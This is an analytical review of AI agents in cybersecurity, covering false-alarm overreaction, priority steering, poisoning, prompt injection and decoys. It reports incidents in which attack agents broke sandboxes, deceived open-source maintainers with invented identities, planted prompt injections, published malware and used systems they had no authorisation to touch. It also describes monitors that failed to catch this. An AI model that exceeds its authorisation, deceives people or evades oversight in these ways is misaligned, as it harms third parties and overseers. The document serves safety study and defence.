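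The pattern of targets is good evidence that the agents act out of habit. But isolating a machine on the attacker's likely route could also be a sensible precaution, so some of the actions OpenSec marks as wrong are debatable, though blocking the billing site is harder to defend. Barnes also points out that all eight models began with the same three lookups in the same order, as if following a memorised procedure. That is weaker evidence, because OpenSec offers only three ways to investigate.

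Barnes also suggests that training models to be helpful rewards them for acting and gives them no reason to hold back when unsure. This is plausible but untested. The instructions may have added to the effect, since they listed every containment tool and gave examples of how to use it.

Planted text explains only some of the wrong actions. GPT-5.2 took a wrong action in 82.5 per cent of runs, but it copied something from a believable fake, such as a false security notice, into a command in only 25 per cent of all runs.

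Reinforcement-learning agents can overreact simply because they were trained without false alarms and so never learned to discount them. Nyberg and colleagues trained one agent in a simulator where every sign of an attack was real, and a second where signs were false or missing 1 per cent of the time. On the cyber range, the first agent waited in 85 per cent of steps and the second in 94 per cent. The first agent also acted on machines linked to the one that raised the alarm, which spread the disruption.

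### Agents and people on the same network

Nyberg and colleagues also provide the human comparison that OpenSec lacks. In each two-hour run, an automated attacker tried to spread through the network while simulated staff sent emails, opened files and logged in to other machines. This ordinary work roughly doubled the chance of each kind of false sign of attack appearing in a 30-second step, from 1.7 to 3.3 per cent. At the higher rate, each kind would appear about eight times in two hours.

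The researchers tested the two trained agents, a fixed rule that responded to every sign of attack, and a defender that did nothing. They also gave the job to five people with experience of analysing logs. One version of the attacker headed for the payroll server, and the other explored more widely. The table shows average scores with the simulated staff at work, and lower is better.

| Defender | Focused attacker: damage from attack | Focused attacker: cost of defence | Exploring attacker: damage from attack | Exploring attacker: cost of defence |
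|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2,883 | 0 | 10,875 | 0 |
| Fixed rule | 1,479 | 8,046 | 2,050 | 10,107 |
| Agent trained without false alarms | 1,435 | 11,770 | 1,815 | 12,456 |
| Agent trained with false alarms | 1,655 | 4,157 | 3,032 | 5,565 |
| People | 2,141 | 815 | 1,806 | 1,069 |

Doing nothing scored better than every agent against the focused attacker. The agents roughly halved the damage from the attack, but they did more harm by disconnecting machines than they prevented. Isolating one office computer for the full two hours carries a penalty of about 600 points, so the agent trained without false alarms caused as much disruption as isolating nearly 20 office computers for that long. Training with false alarms reduced this disruption by about two-thirds.

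Even then, attack damage would have to count about 3.4 times as much for the better agent to be worth using against the focused attacker. The exploring attacker did far more damage when left alone, and against it the same agent did better than doing nothing, with a total score of 8,597 compared with 10,875 (lower is better).

People disconnected much less than any agent and had the lowest total against the exploring attacker, 2,875. Against the focused attacker, their total was 2,956, about the same as doing nothing. Only three people faced the focused attacker and two the exploring one, so these averages are rough. The people also worked from the monitoring system's own dashboard, while the agents saw a simplified summary of the alerts, so better information may explain part of the difference.

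False alarms can also help the attacker. The fixed rule and the agent trained without false alarms suffered more attack damage when the simulated staff were present. Nyberg and colleagues suggest that the attacker gained time while these defenders dealt with harmless activity. In an early version, isolating a machine also unexpectedly stopped it from sending alerts, so the agent could no longer see what was happening there.

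### Steering an agent's priorities

Even with perfect evidence, an agent needs information about what its owner most wants to protect, which can change during an attack. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues, October 2026) describes a way to steer a trained agent towards confidentiality, integrity or availability without retraining it.

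They used a version of the CAGE Challenge 2 network with three extra servers that the normal reward ignores: one for logins, one for a database and one for the website. Confidentiality depends on the login and database servers, integrity on the login and website servers, and availability on all three. A second policy favours actions that protect the servers relevant to the chosen priority. The method then blends the two:

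chance of an action = (1 − α) × its chance under the trained agent + α × its chance under the priority policy

If the trained agent would restore the database server 10 per cent of the time and the priority policy would do so 60 per cent of the time, then with α set to 0.5 the combined policy restores it 35 per cent of the time. An adaptive version sets α to 1 when a relevant server appears to be under attack and to 0 otherwise.

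The researchers measure how well the agent follows the priority with an alignment score:

alignment score = steps in which the agent chose an action that serves the priority / all steps

An agent that does so in 104 of 200 steps scores 0.52. The table gives results for confidentiality on the smallest network, which has 16 machines. Damage is a weighted measure of successful attacks on the three extra servers, and CAGE reward measures how well the agent defended the rest of the network.

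| Agent | Alignment score | CAGE reward | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only monitors | 0.00 | −3,199 | 0.61 |
| Trained agent, no steering | 0.00 | −588 | 0.61 |
| Half steering (α = 0.5) | 0.53 | −991 | 0.29 |
| Full steering (α = 1) | 1.00 | −3,648 | 0.27 |
| Adaptive steering | 0.52 | −970 | 0.28 |
| Retrained with a strong bonus for the priority | 0.90 | −723 | 0.27 |

Steering clearly protected the extra servers, but a higher alignment score didn't always mean much better protection. The score measures the kind of action the agent chose, regardless of what that action achieved. Full steering scored almost twice as high as adaptive steering but reduced the damage by only another 0.01. Full steering also left the rest of the network worse off than a defender that only watched did.

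Retraining the agent with a bonus worked best on this small network, but not on larger ones. With 46 machines and availability as the priority, the retrained agent's alignment score fell to 0.06, while adaptive steering's stayed at 0.51. However, adaptive steering lowered the CAGE reward to −11,206, from −2,102 without steering. It also reacts only after detecting a compromise, so the attacker gets at least one step before the agent responds.

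The availability measure counts disruption by the attacker but not by the defender, whose restores reduce only the CAGE reward. This is a serious gap for a hospital worried about wrong containment, because an agent could follow the availability priority in every step and still keep interrupting the service it was supposed to protect.

An owner can also limit an agent's actions from outside the agent. In *PocketAgents* (2026), defence agents investigate and submit structured requests, and fixed rules determine which requests can go ahead. A hospital could use such rules to require a person's approval before an agent isolates the appointment server. That would prevent some of the most harmful mistakes, but the rules can't be used to check whether an alert is true, and a real intruder could keep copying records until someone approves the request.

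## Why do attack agents go beyond what they were authorised to do?

A penetration-testing contract normally sets limits as well as a goal. The hospital's contract might let the testers attack the guest network and the appointment server at night, forbid deceptive emails to staff, exclude the company that supplies the records software, and give a phone number to call if something breaks.

No contract covers every situation, so human testers fill the gaps with the law, professional habit and common sense. Suppose a tester finds a password that opens both the appointment server and the systems of a private laboratory that analyses the hospital's blood samples. Even if the contract doesn't mention the laboratory, the tester knows that the laboratory never agreed to the test and that breaking into its systems could be a crime. A tester who is unsure can ring the hospital.

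An agent can judge what it is authorised to do only from its training and instructions. If the operator has told it only to reach the records, it may treat the laboratory system as another machine it can log into with the password. Developers can't just train it to stick to obvious routes, because much of its job is to find unexpected ones.

### The AISI incident

AISI's July 2026 exercise compared a new cyber range with an existing one. Seven models made 122 runs in total. The agents had to break through three connected simulated environments and retrieve a flag, as in a capture-the-flag contest. According to OpenAI (2026), AISI's instructions named the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not. AISI had also left internet access open so that the agents could download tools, but it gave them no rules for using it.

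AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, but a maintainer refused the code. The agent had apparently mistaken the project for part of the exercise (Willison, 2026, quoting AISI's technical report). It researched the project's maintainers, invented several people and used one false identity to vouch for code it had submitted under another. When a member of the public warned that the code was malware, the agent denied it and planned to delay a supporting comment so that it would look independent. It also edited its earlier activity to appear harmless.

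As part of the same effort, the agent sent messages and files to real people to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code. It also planted prompt injections where it expected other AI systems to find them. One agent left public notes offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found the accounts and used them.

GPT-5.6 Sol's actions were less dramatic. It used an access token that another company's agent had left in public view, and opened accounts with outside providers while looking for a way into the range. It also exposed a server holding attack code to the internet, though OpenAI reports no evidence that any real system contacted it.

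AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but in several cases only an alert person prevented harm. The activity began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network. AISI stopped every run within an hour.

### Nineteen actions, ten runs

A count of 19 makes the problem look more widespread than it was. Most of the actions came from one sustained line of activity by one agent, and a single plan can easily produce a false account, a message and a malicious file. The share of runs with a violation is more informative:

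violation rate = runs with at least one unsanctioned action / all runs

| Model | Runs | Runs with a violation | Violation rate | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

The overall rate of 8 per cent is not a good estimate for any of these models. Mythos 5 exceeded its authorisation in about one run in five. The other five models averaged only nine runs each, too few to show that any one of them reliably stays within its limits.

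The runs also influenced one another. Some agents reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind, and GPT-5.6 Sol's only run with a violation involved a token from another company's agent. The nine Mythos 5 runs are therefore weaker evidence than nine independent runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol might have behaved differently if it had been the only model tested. To measure each model's violation rate, testers have to keep the runs separate and remove anything an agent leaves in public before the next run starts.

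### Why AISI thinks it happened

Nobody told the agents to deceive anyone. AISI believes they did so because they kept looking for a way to finish a hard task. In a number of runs, a mistake in AISI's instructions also led the agent to conclude wrongly that it could not solve the task within its limits. This mistake can't be the whole explanation, because agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

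AISI had not told the agents to leave outside systems alone or to avoid deceiving people. It had been unclear whether models needed such instructions, since their developers already train them to behave acceptably. Open internet access let the agents act on real targets, and AISI had not designed its monitoring to watch an evaluation as it ran.

The agents made the attempts partly because they were persistent, the task appeared impossible and instructions were missing. The attempts reached real people and went on for three days because access was open and monitoring was weak. Fixing only the access and monitoring would protect outsiders during tests, but the same agent would still be prone to making such attempts if a client later gave it a live connection.

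### Agents that broke out and tests left open

Several other companies disclosed incidents in the same summer. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, objects to grouping the incidents together. OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, Anthropic and Meta had connected tests to the internet by mistake, and AISI had connected its tests on purpose.

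The breakout happened during ExploitGym, a test of whether models can build working attacks. OpenAI's technical report describes how agents in a supposedly isolated environment exploited a previously unknown flaw in the service that supplied their software packages to reach the internet. They targeted Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, as a possible source of solutions to their tasks. Using login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, along with flaws in the platform's systems, they broke into parts of its production infrastructure between 11 and 13 July and copied four private code repositories. The agents were trying to cheat on the test. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations.

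The agents had also used the package service as a message board to share login details and methods. An outside inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes took part in the unsanctioned activity (summarised in Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

Impossible tasks seem to have contributed here too. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Hard tasks also keep agents working for longer, which gives them more time to explore. OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the board.

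OpenAI had received warnings. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual scanning inside its research network, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, the company took the compromised service offline, then resumed its cyber tests two days later. By 8 July, agents had rebuilt the message board using another method.

The Anthropic incidents needed no breakout. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own tests for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in tests built by Irregular. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up error had left the connection open. It later found a fourth case:

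- Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software comes. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the agent used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional target with almost the same name. It did so in four separate runs, and in one of them it downloaded user data and deleted an account.
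- An internal research model broke into another organisation's system after its assigned target shut down.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work, and it went on to break into a third party's machine.

In its first search, Anthropic found violations in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. AISI's rate was about one in 12, but the difference is weak evidence about which organisation had safer agents, because Anthropic counted runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. Many of those agents presumably never found the connection or had no reason to look for it. A client needs to know the violation rate among agents that could not make progress within their authorised scope and had a way to go outside it.

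OpenAI had a similar accident at Irregular, where a fictional target's name matched a real web domain and the model broke into the real website. Meta disclosed that a testing error had given one of its models internet access, and that the model then exploited a vulnerability at another company.

Ciaran Martin considers the lack of monitoring the common failure. The victims can't be relied on to detect intrusions themselves, since the two organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach had not noticed them. Monitoring also helps only if staff are ready to stop a run. OpenAI's responders traced the June alert to the right evaluation but advised that it could continue.

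### Did the agents think the targets were fictional?

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, because the models had received false information about their surroundings. By September it had changed its mind. It concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, and that they had been reckless about possible harm (Anthropic, 2026). It also regretted having made strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

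The PyPI case shows why attack agents go beyond what they were authorised to do. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that the internet around it was a simulation. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the same model the results that the agent had received from its tools, one at a time. The copies judged 79 per cent of these results to be signs of a real system, but during the incident the agent had clearly said that the system was real after about 1 per cent of its actions.

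Anthropic then edited what the agent had just seen and restarted the run from chosen points. One edit added evidence of a real system just before the agent committed to publishing the package. This raised the share of replays in which the agent said the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it still went ahead in about 45 per cent of replays, much the same as before. If the agent had been going ahead because it believed nobody could get hurt, more doubt about that should have made it more cautious.

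When Anthropic inserted a line stating outright that the machine was live on the public internet, the agent never continued by its original route, although in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Its stated belief therefore had some influence on its actions, but it took overwhelming evidence to change them.

Belief in a simulation cannot explain what Opus 4.7 did, because that model knew its target was real. Asked at various points during the attack, it said so 89 per cent of the time, but it also said 75 per cent of the time that it had permission. It had reasoned that a company with the right name, reachable from the exercise network, must be part of the exercise. When Anthropic asked who had granted the permission, the model conceded every time that nobody had. The replays show the same pattern:

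| Change to what Opus 4.7 saw | Replays in which it engaged with the real company's system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the business had existed for years | 67% |
| A notice on the system saying that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Most of the remaining 23 per cent only read information. The model could evidently follow a stated limit, but it hardly ever checked for one. Doubts about the company's ownership or the agent's permission appeared in its written reasoning in only 1.5 per cent of replays.

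The internal research model is the best example of how misleading one run can be. It stopped attacking after it recognised the name of a real company, and Anthropic's first account treated this as encouraging. When Anthropic reran the model many times from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of attempts.

The evidence is mixed on whether the agent in AISI's case believed its actions were real, and AISI says it cannot be certain when the agent understood that they were. An agent that posts a comment made to look independent clearly expects someone to read it, but it might do the same for a maintainer it believed was fictional.

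### A flaw in the test or in the model?

Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute holds the people who set up these tests mostly responsible. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Scientific American. Willison likewise finds AISI's result unsurprising, because the institute had given agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards.

Experiments provide good support for this view. Anthropic replayed the internal research model's run with an instruction that it could end a broken task without penalty, and the model gave up within four turns of losing its target every time. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions.

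Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, concludes instead from the same incidents that unauthorised behaviour is probably hard to train away. Agents from several developers chose unauthorised routes when these looked useful, even though the developers have very strong commercial reasons to prevent it.

Training can encourage agents to go beyond what they were authorised to do. OpenAI describes an agent told to give a post on a practice social media site a particular time stamp, although the site had no function for setting one. The agent found that it had excessive privileges on the machine, used them to change the time and received a reward. OpenAI found that this sort of out-of-bounds probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion.

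Anthropic made a related mistake with Mythos 5. It had built training tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason and that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic left these tasks out of the final version, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy. It now thinks that leaving them out contributed to the model's behaviour. In a later experiment, it trained an earlier copy of Mythos 5 with more tasks of this kind. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, that copy averaged about 2.8 and the released model averaged 4.1.

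The agents were able to reach real systems because the tests were flawed, and those flaws also created much of the pressure to look for forbidden routes. But Mythos 5 behaved much worse than other models in the same exercises, and that difference comes from a problem in the model itself. If the test had been configured well, the model's owners would only have found the problem later.

### How to test scope safely

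AISI is extending the detailed network controls it already had in its other evaluations to its cyber ranges. Staff will have to justify internet access each time, and new monitoring will flag or block out-of-scope actions during a run. AISI is also adding checks that each task can be solved by the intended route, and it plans an independent review by METR.

Better instructions also help, but their effect fades. Anthropic inserted a message into the Mythos 5 run reminding the agent that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The agent stopped 90 per cent of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next move, 55 per cent with one turn in between, and 40 per cent with three. These agents were already going out of scope, so a clear rule at the start might have worked better. But the incidents involved 10 to 34 hours of work per run, and an operator shouldn't assume that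 an agent will give an opening instruction the same weight a thousand steps later.

To find out whether an agent will stay in scope, testers have to give it a chance to leave, which they can do without involving outsiders. Anthropic built a simulated internet and set tasks that agents could solve only by going outside the permitted systems. It counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into a third party. In a separate set of coding tasks, it counted attempts to cross the sandbox boundary.

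| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 do improve on Mythos 5, as Anthropic emphasises, but on the first test neither did better than the much older Opus 4.6. The models also rank differently on the two tests. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox but took a severely harmful action in a third of the runs on the other test, so a good result on one kind of boundary doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

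The percentages are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the AI system running the simulation was trying to provoke bad behaviour. A more serious problem is that whenever a model did something severely harmful, it had correctly written that at least part of the situation was fake. The test therefore can't show what the model would do to people it believed were real.

Testers can learn more by varying one condition at a time. For the hospital, they could build a copy of its network and connect it to an imitation laboratory that accepts the same password. The agent would have a permitted route to the records in half the runs and no permitted route in the rest. Within each half, some instructions would forbid entering the laboratory and others would not mention it. Every agent would have a working command for giving up. If agents entered the laboratory only when they had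 no permitted route, the impossible task would be the likely cause. If they entered it despite the ban, the hospital would need a technical barrier as well as an instruction.

The score should come from the network's own records, and it should include attempts that a barrier blocked:

scope violation rate = runs with at least one out-of-scope attempt / runs in which the agent found an out-of-scope target

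If testers calculate the rate using only runs in which the agent found such a target, it won't look low just because most agents never came across the laboratory. Testers should also report how often agents found it, since a more capable agent may find it more often.

They also need to test the monitor. One of Anthropic's monitors, an AI model that reviews an agent's work afterwards, flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident, because the agent's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. It flagged about 50 per cent when the reasoning was removed. Yet the same monitor would probably have missed the internal research model's intrusion if that model had not written about the harm it had caused. A monitor should therefore judge the actions once with the agent's reasoning and once without it.

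Blocking an action doesn't necessarily end the attempt. Claude Code has a separate filter that checks each action before it runs, and Anthropic found that it would have denied 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions. In replays, the agent often responded to a denial by trying something similar. Testers should let such runs continue inside the simulation to see whether the agent gives up or finds an action that the filter allows.

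## How can an adversary mislead an agent?

An adversary can make an agent fail by interfering with its training, the observations it receives, the text it reads or the environment it explores. Intruders can use these methods against defence agents, and defenders can use some of them against attack agents, for example by leaving a false password where the agent will find it.

### Tampering with training

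In training poisoning, an adversary falsifies the situations a reinforcement-learning agent meets in training, which can teach it to make bad decisions. Han, Hubczenko and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence*, tested this on an emulated network of 100 machines. An intruder starts out controlling a few machines and spreads towards a critical server. At each step, the defence agent can isolate and repair a machine, reconnect one, move the server elsewhere or do nothing. Without tampering, the best policies saved the server and preserved 92 machines in one set-up and 82 in another.

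The intruder could see about a third of the network in the first set-up and half in the second. It had no access to the defender's model, so it trained a stand-in model on the part it could see and used that to choose which readings to falsify. At each training step, it could make one or two clean machines look compromised and one or two compromised machines look clean. It chose the changes that made the best response look least attractive.

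In the strongest version of the attack, the intruder saw half the network and falsified up to four readings per step. Agents trained under this attack lost the critical server in almost every experiment. With ordinary detection errors, the defence worked about as well as it did without them, provided its sensors caught at least 75 per cent of compromised machines. Adding random errors to an agent's observations is therefore a poor way to predict how it would cope with errors chosen by an adversary. The attack also worked when the defender used a different learning algorithm from the intruder's stand-in model, so keeping the defender's model secret did not protect it.

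Han and colleagues also tried adding corrected readings to the training data. Their method corrects the readings by searching for the few changes that would make the agent's preferred action look best. This reduced the share of experiments in which the server was compromised to below 30 per cent on average, even when the defender misjudged the number of false readings. It also slowed training considerably, and the researchers did not test it against an intruder who knew about it.

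### Changing what the agent sees

Molina-Markham, Miniter and colleagues (2021) consider it unrealistic that an intruder would mislead a defence agent by rewriting the defender's logs. An intruder with that much control would hardly need to fool the agent first, and organisations can protect their logs with cryptography. The researchers think an intruder is more likely to act on the network in ways that make accurate logs misleading. They built FARLAND, a framework for training and testing defence agents, partly to study this threat.

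Suppose the hospital's defence agent counts file transfers, web requests and failed logins on each machine. An intruder on an office computer could make harmless transfers every night until a theft of patient records looked routine. The intruder could also cause login failures on a clean machine to make it look infected. Every log entry would be true, so protecting the logs from tampering would not help.

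Molina-Markham and colleagues give an example in which an intruder tries to steal data from a network of ten machines. Trained against a conventional intruder, their best agent learned to move it into a fake network, where it stole worthless files. When they repeated the training with an intruder that also took actions resembling those of ordinary users, the intruder usually stole the real data, and the agent never learned a suitable policy. The example, which the researchers offer as an illustration, shows that the attack can work without any access to the agent's data, but results from one small network don't show how often it would work elsewhere.

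An intruder can use the same approach after the agent is trained. It could create harmless activity, like the staff work that distracted some of Nyberg and colleagues' defence agents, and time it to cover the real attack.

### Planting text

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its operator's instructions and the evidence it is examining as one stream of text. Developers can label the evidence as untrusted and train the model to ignore commands inside it. But the model still has to interpret the text to decide what counts as a command, and can get this wrong.

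A defence agent cannot avoid hostile text, because attackers write much of the evidence it needs. They choose the wording of a phishing email, the names of their files and part of what a web server records about their requests. Removing everything that looks like an instruction would destroy evidence, because phishing emails are largely made up of instructions.

Planted text can also mislead an agent without containing any commands. A false note saying that maintenance staff are working on the appointment server tonight might cause the hospital's agent to leave an intruder alone. A model trained to ignore embedded commands could still treat the note as true.

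Even a low success rate can be enough, because an attacker can usually try again:

chance that at least one attempt works = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here p is the chance that a single attempt works and n is the number of attempts. If each planted email has a 2 per cent chance of fooling the agent, 100 emails have an 87 per cent chance of fooling it at least once. This assumes that the attempts are independent. Near-identical emails probably tend to fail together, but an attacker who can see the agent's responses can learn from them.

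Measured rates vary greatly with the agent. The OpenSec figure for GPT-5.2 was 25 per cent of runs. *AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026) tested planted text on attack agents, using a web application with one real flaw and a separate fake page. A language model wrote the fake page's replies. If an agent kept probing the page, the replies eventually included a request for its API key, the credential that gives the agent access to its own language model.

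The researchers ran eight agents with two models each, three times per combination. Agents handed over the key in 9 of the 48 runs. When the fake page always requested the key after three interactions, regardless of the agent's behavior, agents handed it over in only 5 runs.

All nine successes came from two agents, CAI and PentestAgent. They gave up the key in all six runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and in three of six with the more capable DeepSeek-V4-Pro. CAI's instructions tell the model to check replies for malicious content, but it still supplied the key when the request looked like a plausible part of the attack.

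Some agents resisted because their models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, identified the request as an attempt to steal a credential and refused. Another agent, Strix, was protected because it runs its attack tools in a sandbox that cannot reach the key. The sandbox is the safer protection to rely on because it would work even if the text misled the model. The hospital could similarly prevent the agent that reads suspicious emails from resetting accounts. A planted email might still cause a wrong verdict, but it couldn't directly lock a doctor out.

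Many published defences against prompt injection have failed when testers adapted their attacks to them, so a low attack success rate on a fixed list of planted texts is weak evidence that an agent is safe.

### Decoys for attack agents

A honeypot is a decoy system with no legitimate use, so any contact with it is suspicious. The first honeypots designed for AI attackers relied on planted instructions, which developers increasingly train models to resist, according to *Say Shibboleth* (2026). Newer ones try to keep the agent busy with believable files, passwords and services.

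*AgentSnare* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of decoy on 15 web applications with known flaws. Four models each attacked every application, making 60 combinations of model and application. Each combination had three attempts of up to 200 tool calls, and the table shows how many combinations had at least one attempt that exploited the real application.

| Defence | Combinations exploited, out of 60 | Tool calls spent on the decoy | Claimed successes based on decoy evidence |
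|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | – | – |
| 13 fixed decoys and planted texts | 29 | – | – |
| Cowrie, a prebuilt fake computer | 19 | 15.6% | 28.9% |
| HoneyLLMd, with replies from a language model | 13 | 28.4% | 71.4% |
| AgentSnare | 0 | 49.9% | 89.5% |

The 13 fixed items made no difference to the total. Agents ignored six because those items were unrelated to the investigation. They dropped another five after one or two quick checks, and disregarded the last two because they already had better evidence of a real flaw. AgentSnare instead invents files and passwords to suit what the agent is looking for. It records everything it invents, so the details still match when the agent checks them again.

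AgentSnare's perfect score supports the claim that it can divert these agents for 200 calls. However, AgentSnare leaves the real application open throughout, and agents spent about half their calls on the decoy. With a budget of 2,000 calls, some might have gone back and finished the real attack.

### Moving the attacker to a copy

Another defence diverts suspected attackers from the real application to an isolated copy. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) had language models read an application's code before deployment, plan decoys for it and predict where attackers would strike. If a visitor then touches a decoy, uses a planted credential or attacks one of the predicted weak points, a router sends all the visitor's later requests to the copy.

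On 40 tasks, the decoys reduced Claude Opus 4.8's successful attacks on the real application from 26 to 5. The researchers had designed the decoys using these tasks and this attacker, so they also tested ARTEX, an attack framework that criminals and spies used in real intrusions in 2026. ARTEX's successes fell from 20 of 40 to none, although only 31 of the defended runs were valid. On 20 new tasks, ARTEX's successes fell from 15 to none.

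ARTEX still broke into the copy in 14 of the first 40 tasks and 12 of the 20 new ones. The router usually identified ARTEX early enough to prevent harm, after a median of six requests on the first set and five on the second.

The decoys' contribution is less clear. In the 51 valid ARTEX runs, the router identified the attacker 28 times from an attack on a predicted weak point and 23 times from a decoy or fake page. An ordinary filter might have caught some of the 28, but Roh and colleagues did not test one or compare rerouting attackers with simply blocking them. They also let each attacker keep a single identity, although an attacker that changed its address could start again as a new visitor.

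Rerouting also creates a risk for legitimate users, because the router never sends anyone back to the real application. If it mistook a hospital receptionist for an attacker, the receptionist would keep booking appointments on the copy. An automated visitor that followed ordinary links never triggered rerouting in 117 runs, but it did not log in, search or upload files as real users would.

### Do decoys prevent theft or detect it?

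A decoy can seem to prevent an attack that other security measures actually prevented. To measure the decoy's effect separately, Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, had a small language model attack a records service that leaked a real access key. The model stole the records in all 20 sessions, but in none of 20 after Ghifiardi closed the leak. It also stole them in none of 20 sessions when Ghifiardi closed the leak and planted a false key in its place, so the decoy prevented no further thefts.

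The false key revealed the attacker, which tried to use it in 19 of the 20 sessions and lost its access each time. A decoy's position seems to matter, because in an earlier trial another small model ignored decoys placed beside the leak and used the real key. However, that trial had only one session for each of two decoy designs. In the main experiment, the model was told where to look and how to export the records, so the experiment did not test whether an agent exploring on its own would find the false key.

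Decoys normally produce few false positives because authorised people have no reason to touch them, but this may not hold for AI systems. In a further trial, Ghifiardi gave a legitimate agent the correct key, but it used the decoy key and was locked out for 15 minutes. In another trial, a legitimate agent saw the decoy and left it alone. Two agents are too few to establish a false-positive rate, but a hospital that uses AI assistants should make any automatic lockout easy to reverse.

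### Do newer models still fall for decoys?

An attack agent can mislead its operator by reporting a decoy as a real discovery. ARTEX, running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 120 defended tasks. In 20 of those tasks, it had no working attack. Claude Opus 4.8 never reported a planted secret as genuine in 80 runs.

ARTEX sometimes recognised one decoy but still reported another as real. In one run, it concluded that a leaked administrator password was a decoy because the login failed, then reported a planted key from the same file as genuine. Its report called something a decoy or trap in ten runs, and in five of those it also presented another planted secret as real. An authorised tester could make the same mistake, so a client with decoys on its network should check the tester's findings against a list of those decoys.

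The results don't establish whether Opus 4.8 is harder to fool than the older Opus 4.6 or just faced easier decoys. Opus 4.6's record looks much worse, with 92 per cent of its claimed successes against AgentSnare based on decoy evidence. But AgentSnare's decoys grow during the attack, and the experiments also differed in their instructions and in how they counted deception.

A decoy can slow an agent down even when the agent resists it. Wang, Yu and Sun found that a fixed fake page made agents take longer and use more text, although they still exploited the real flaw in 44 of 48 runs, compared with 46 without any defence. AgentTrap's changing replies lowered this to 38, eight fewer than without any defence. CAI and PentestAgent running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash accounted for five of those eight, and 10 of the 16 combinations of agent and model still succeeded every time.

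### Fixed attacks and adaptive red-teaming

A fixed attack set tests every agent with the same attacks. An adaptive red team studies the agent it is attacking and changes its methods to exploit the weaknesses it finds. Agents can do much worse against the adaptive team. *Trident* (2026) generated attack policies against trained defence agents and compared them with the usual simulated attacker. Four of the defenders came from CAGE Challenge 4, a later contest in which five agents guard a larger company network, and one came from another cyber gym, CyberWheel. Lower scores are worse for the defender.

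| Defender | Score against usual attacker | Score against Trident | Points lost | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE 4: GNN | −202 | −2,084 | 1,881 | 930% |
| CAGE 4: HMARL3 | −133 | −850 | 717 | 541% |
| CAGE 4: HMARL4 | −941 | −2,242 | 1,301 | 138% |
| CAGE 4: MARL | −171 | −1,717 | 1,546 | 903% |
| CyberWheel: PPO | 4,575 | 36 | 4,539 | 99% |

*Trident* gives an average relative loss of 628 per cent for the four CAGE defenders, but this figure needs care:

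relative loss = points lost / size of the original score

A defender whose score started close to zero can have a huge relative loss even if it loses fewer points than the others. HMARL3 lost the fewest points of the four defenders and still had the best score against Trident, yet its relative loss was almost four times HMARL4's. The results are good evidence that each defender has serious weaknesses the usual attacker misses, but they do not show how often a real intruder would find them.

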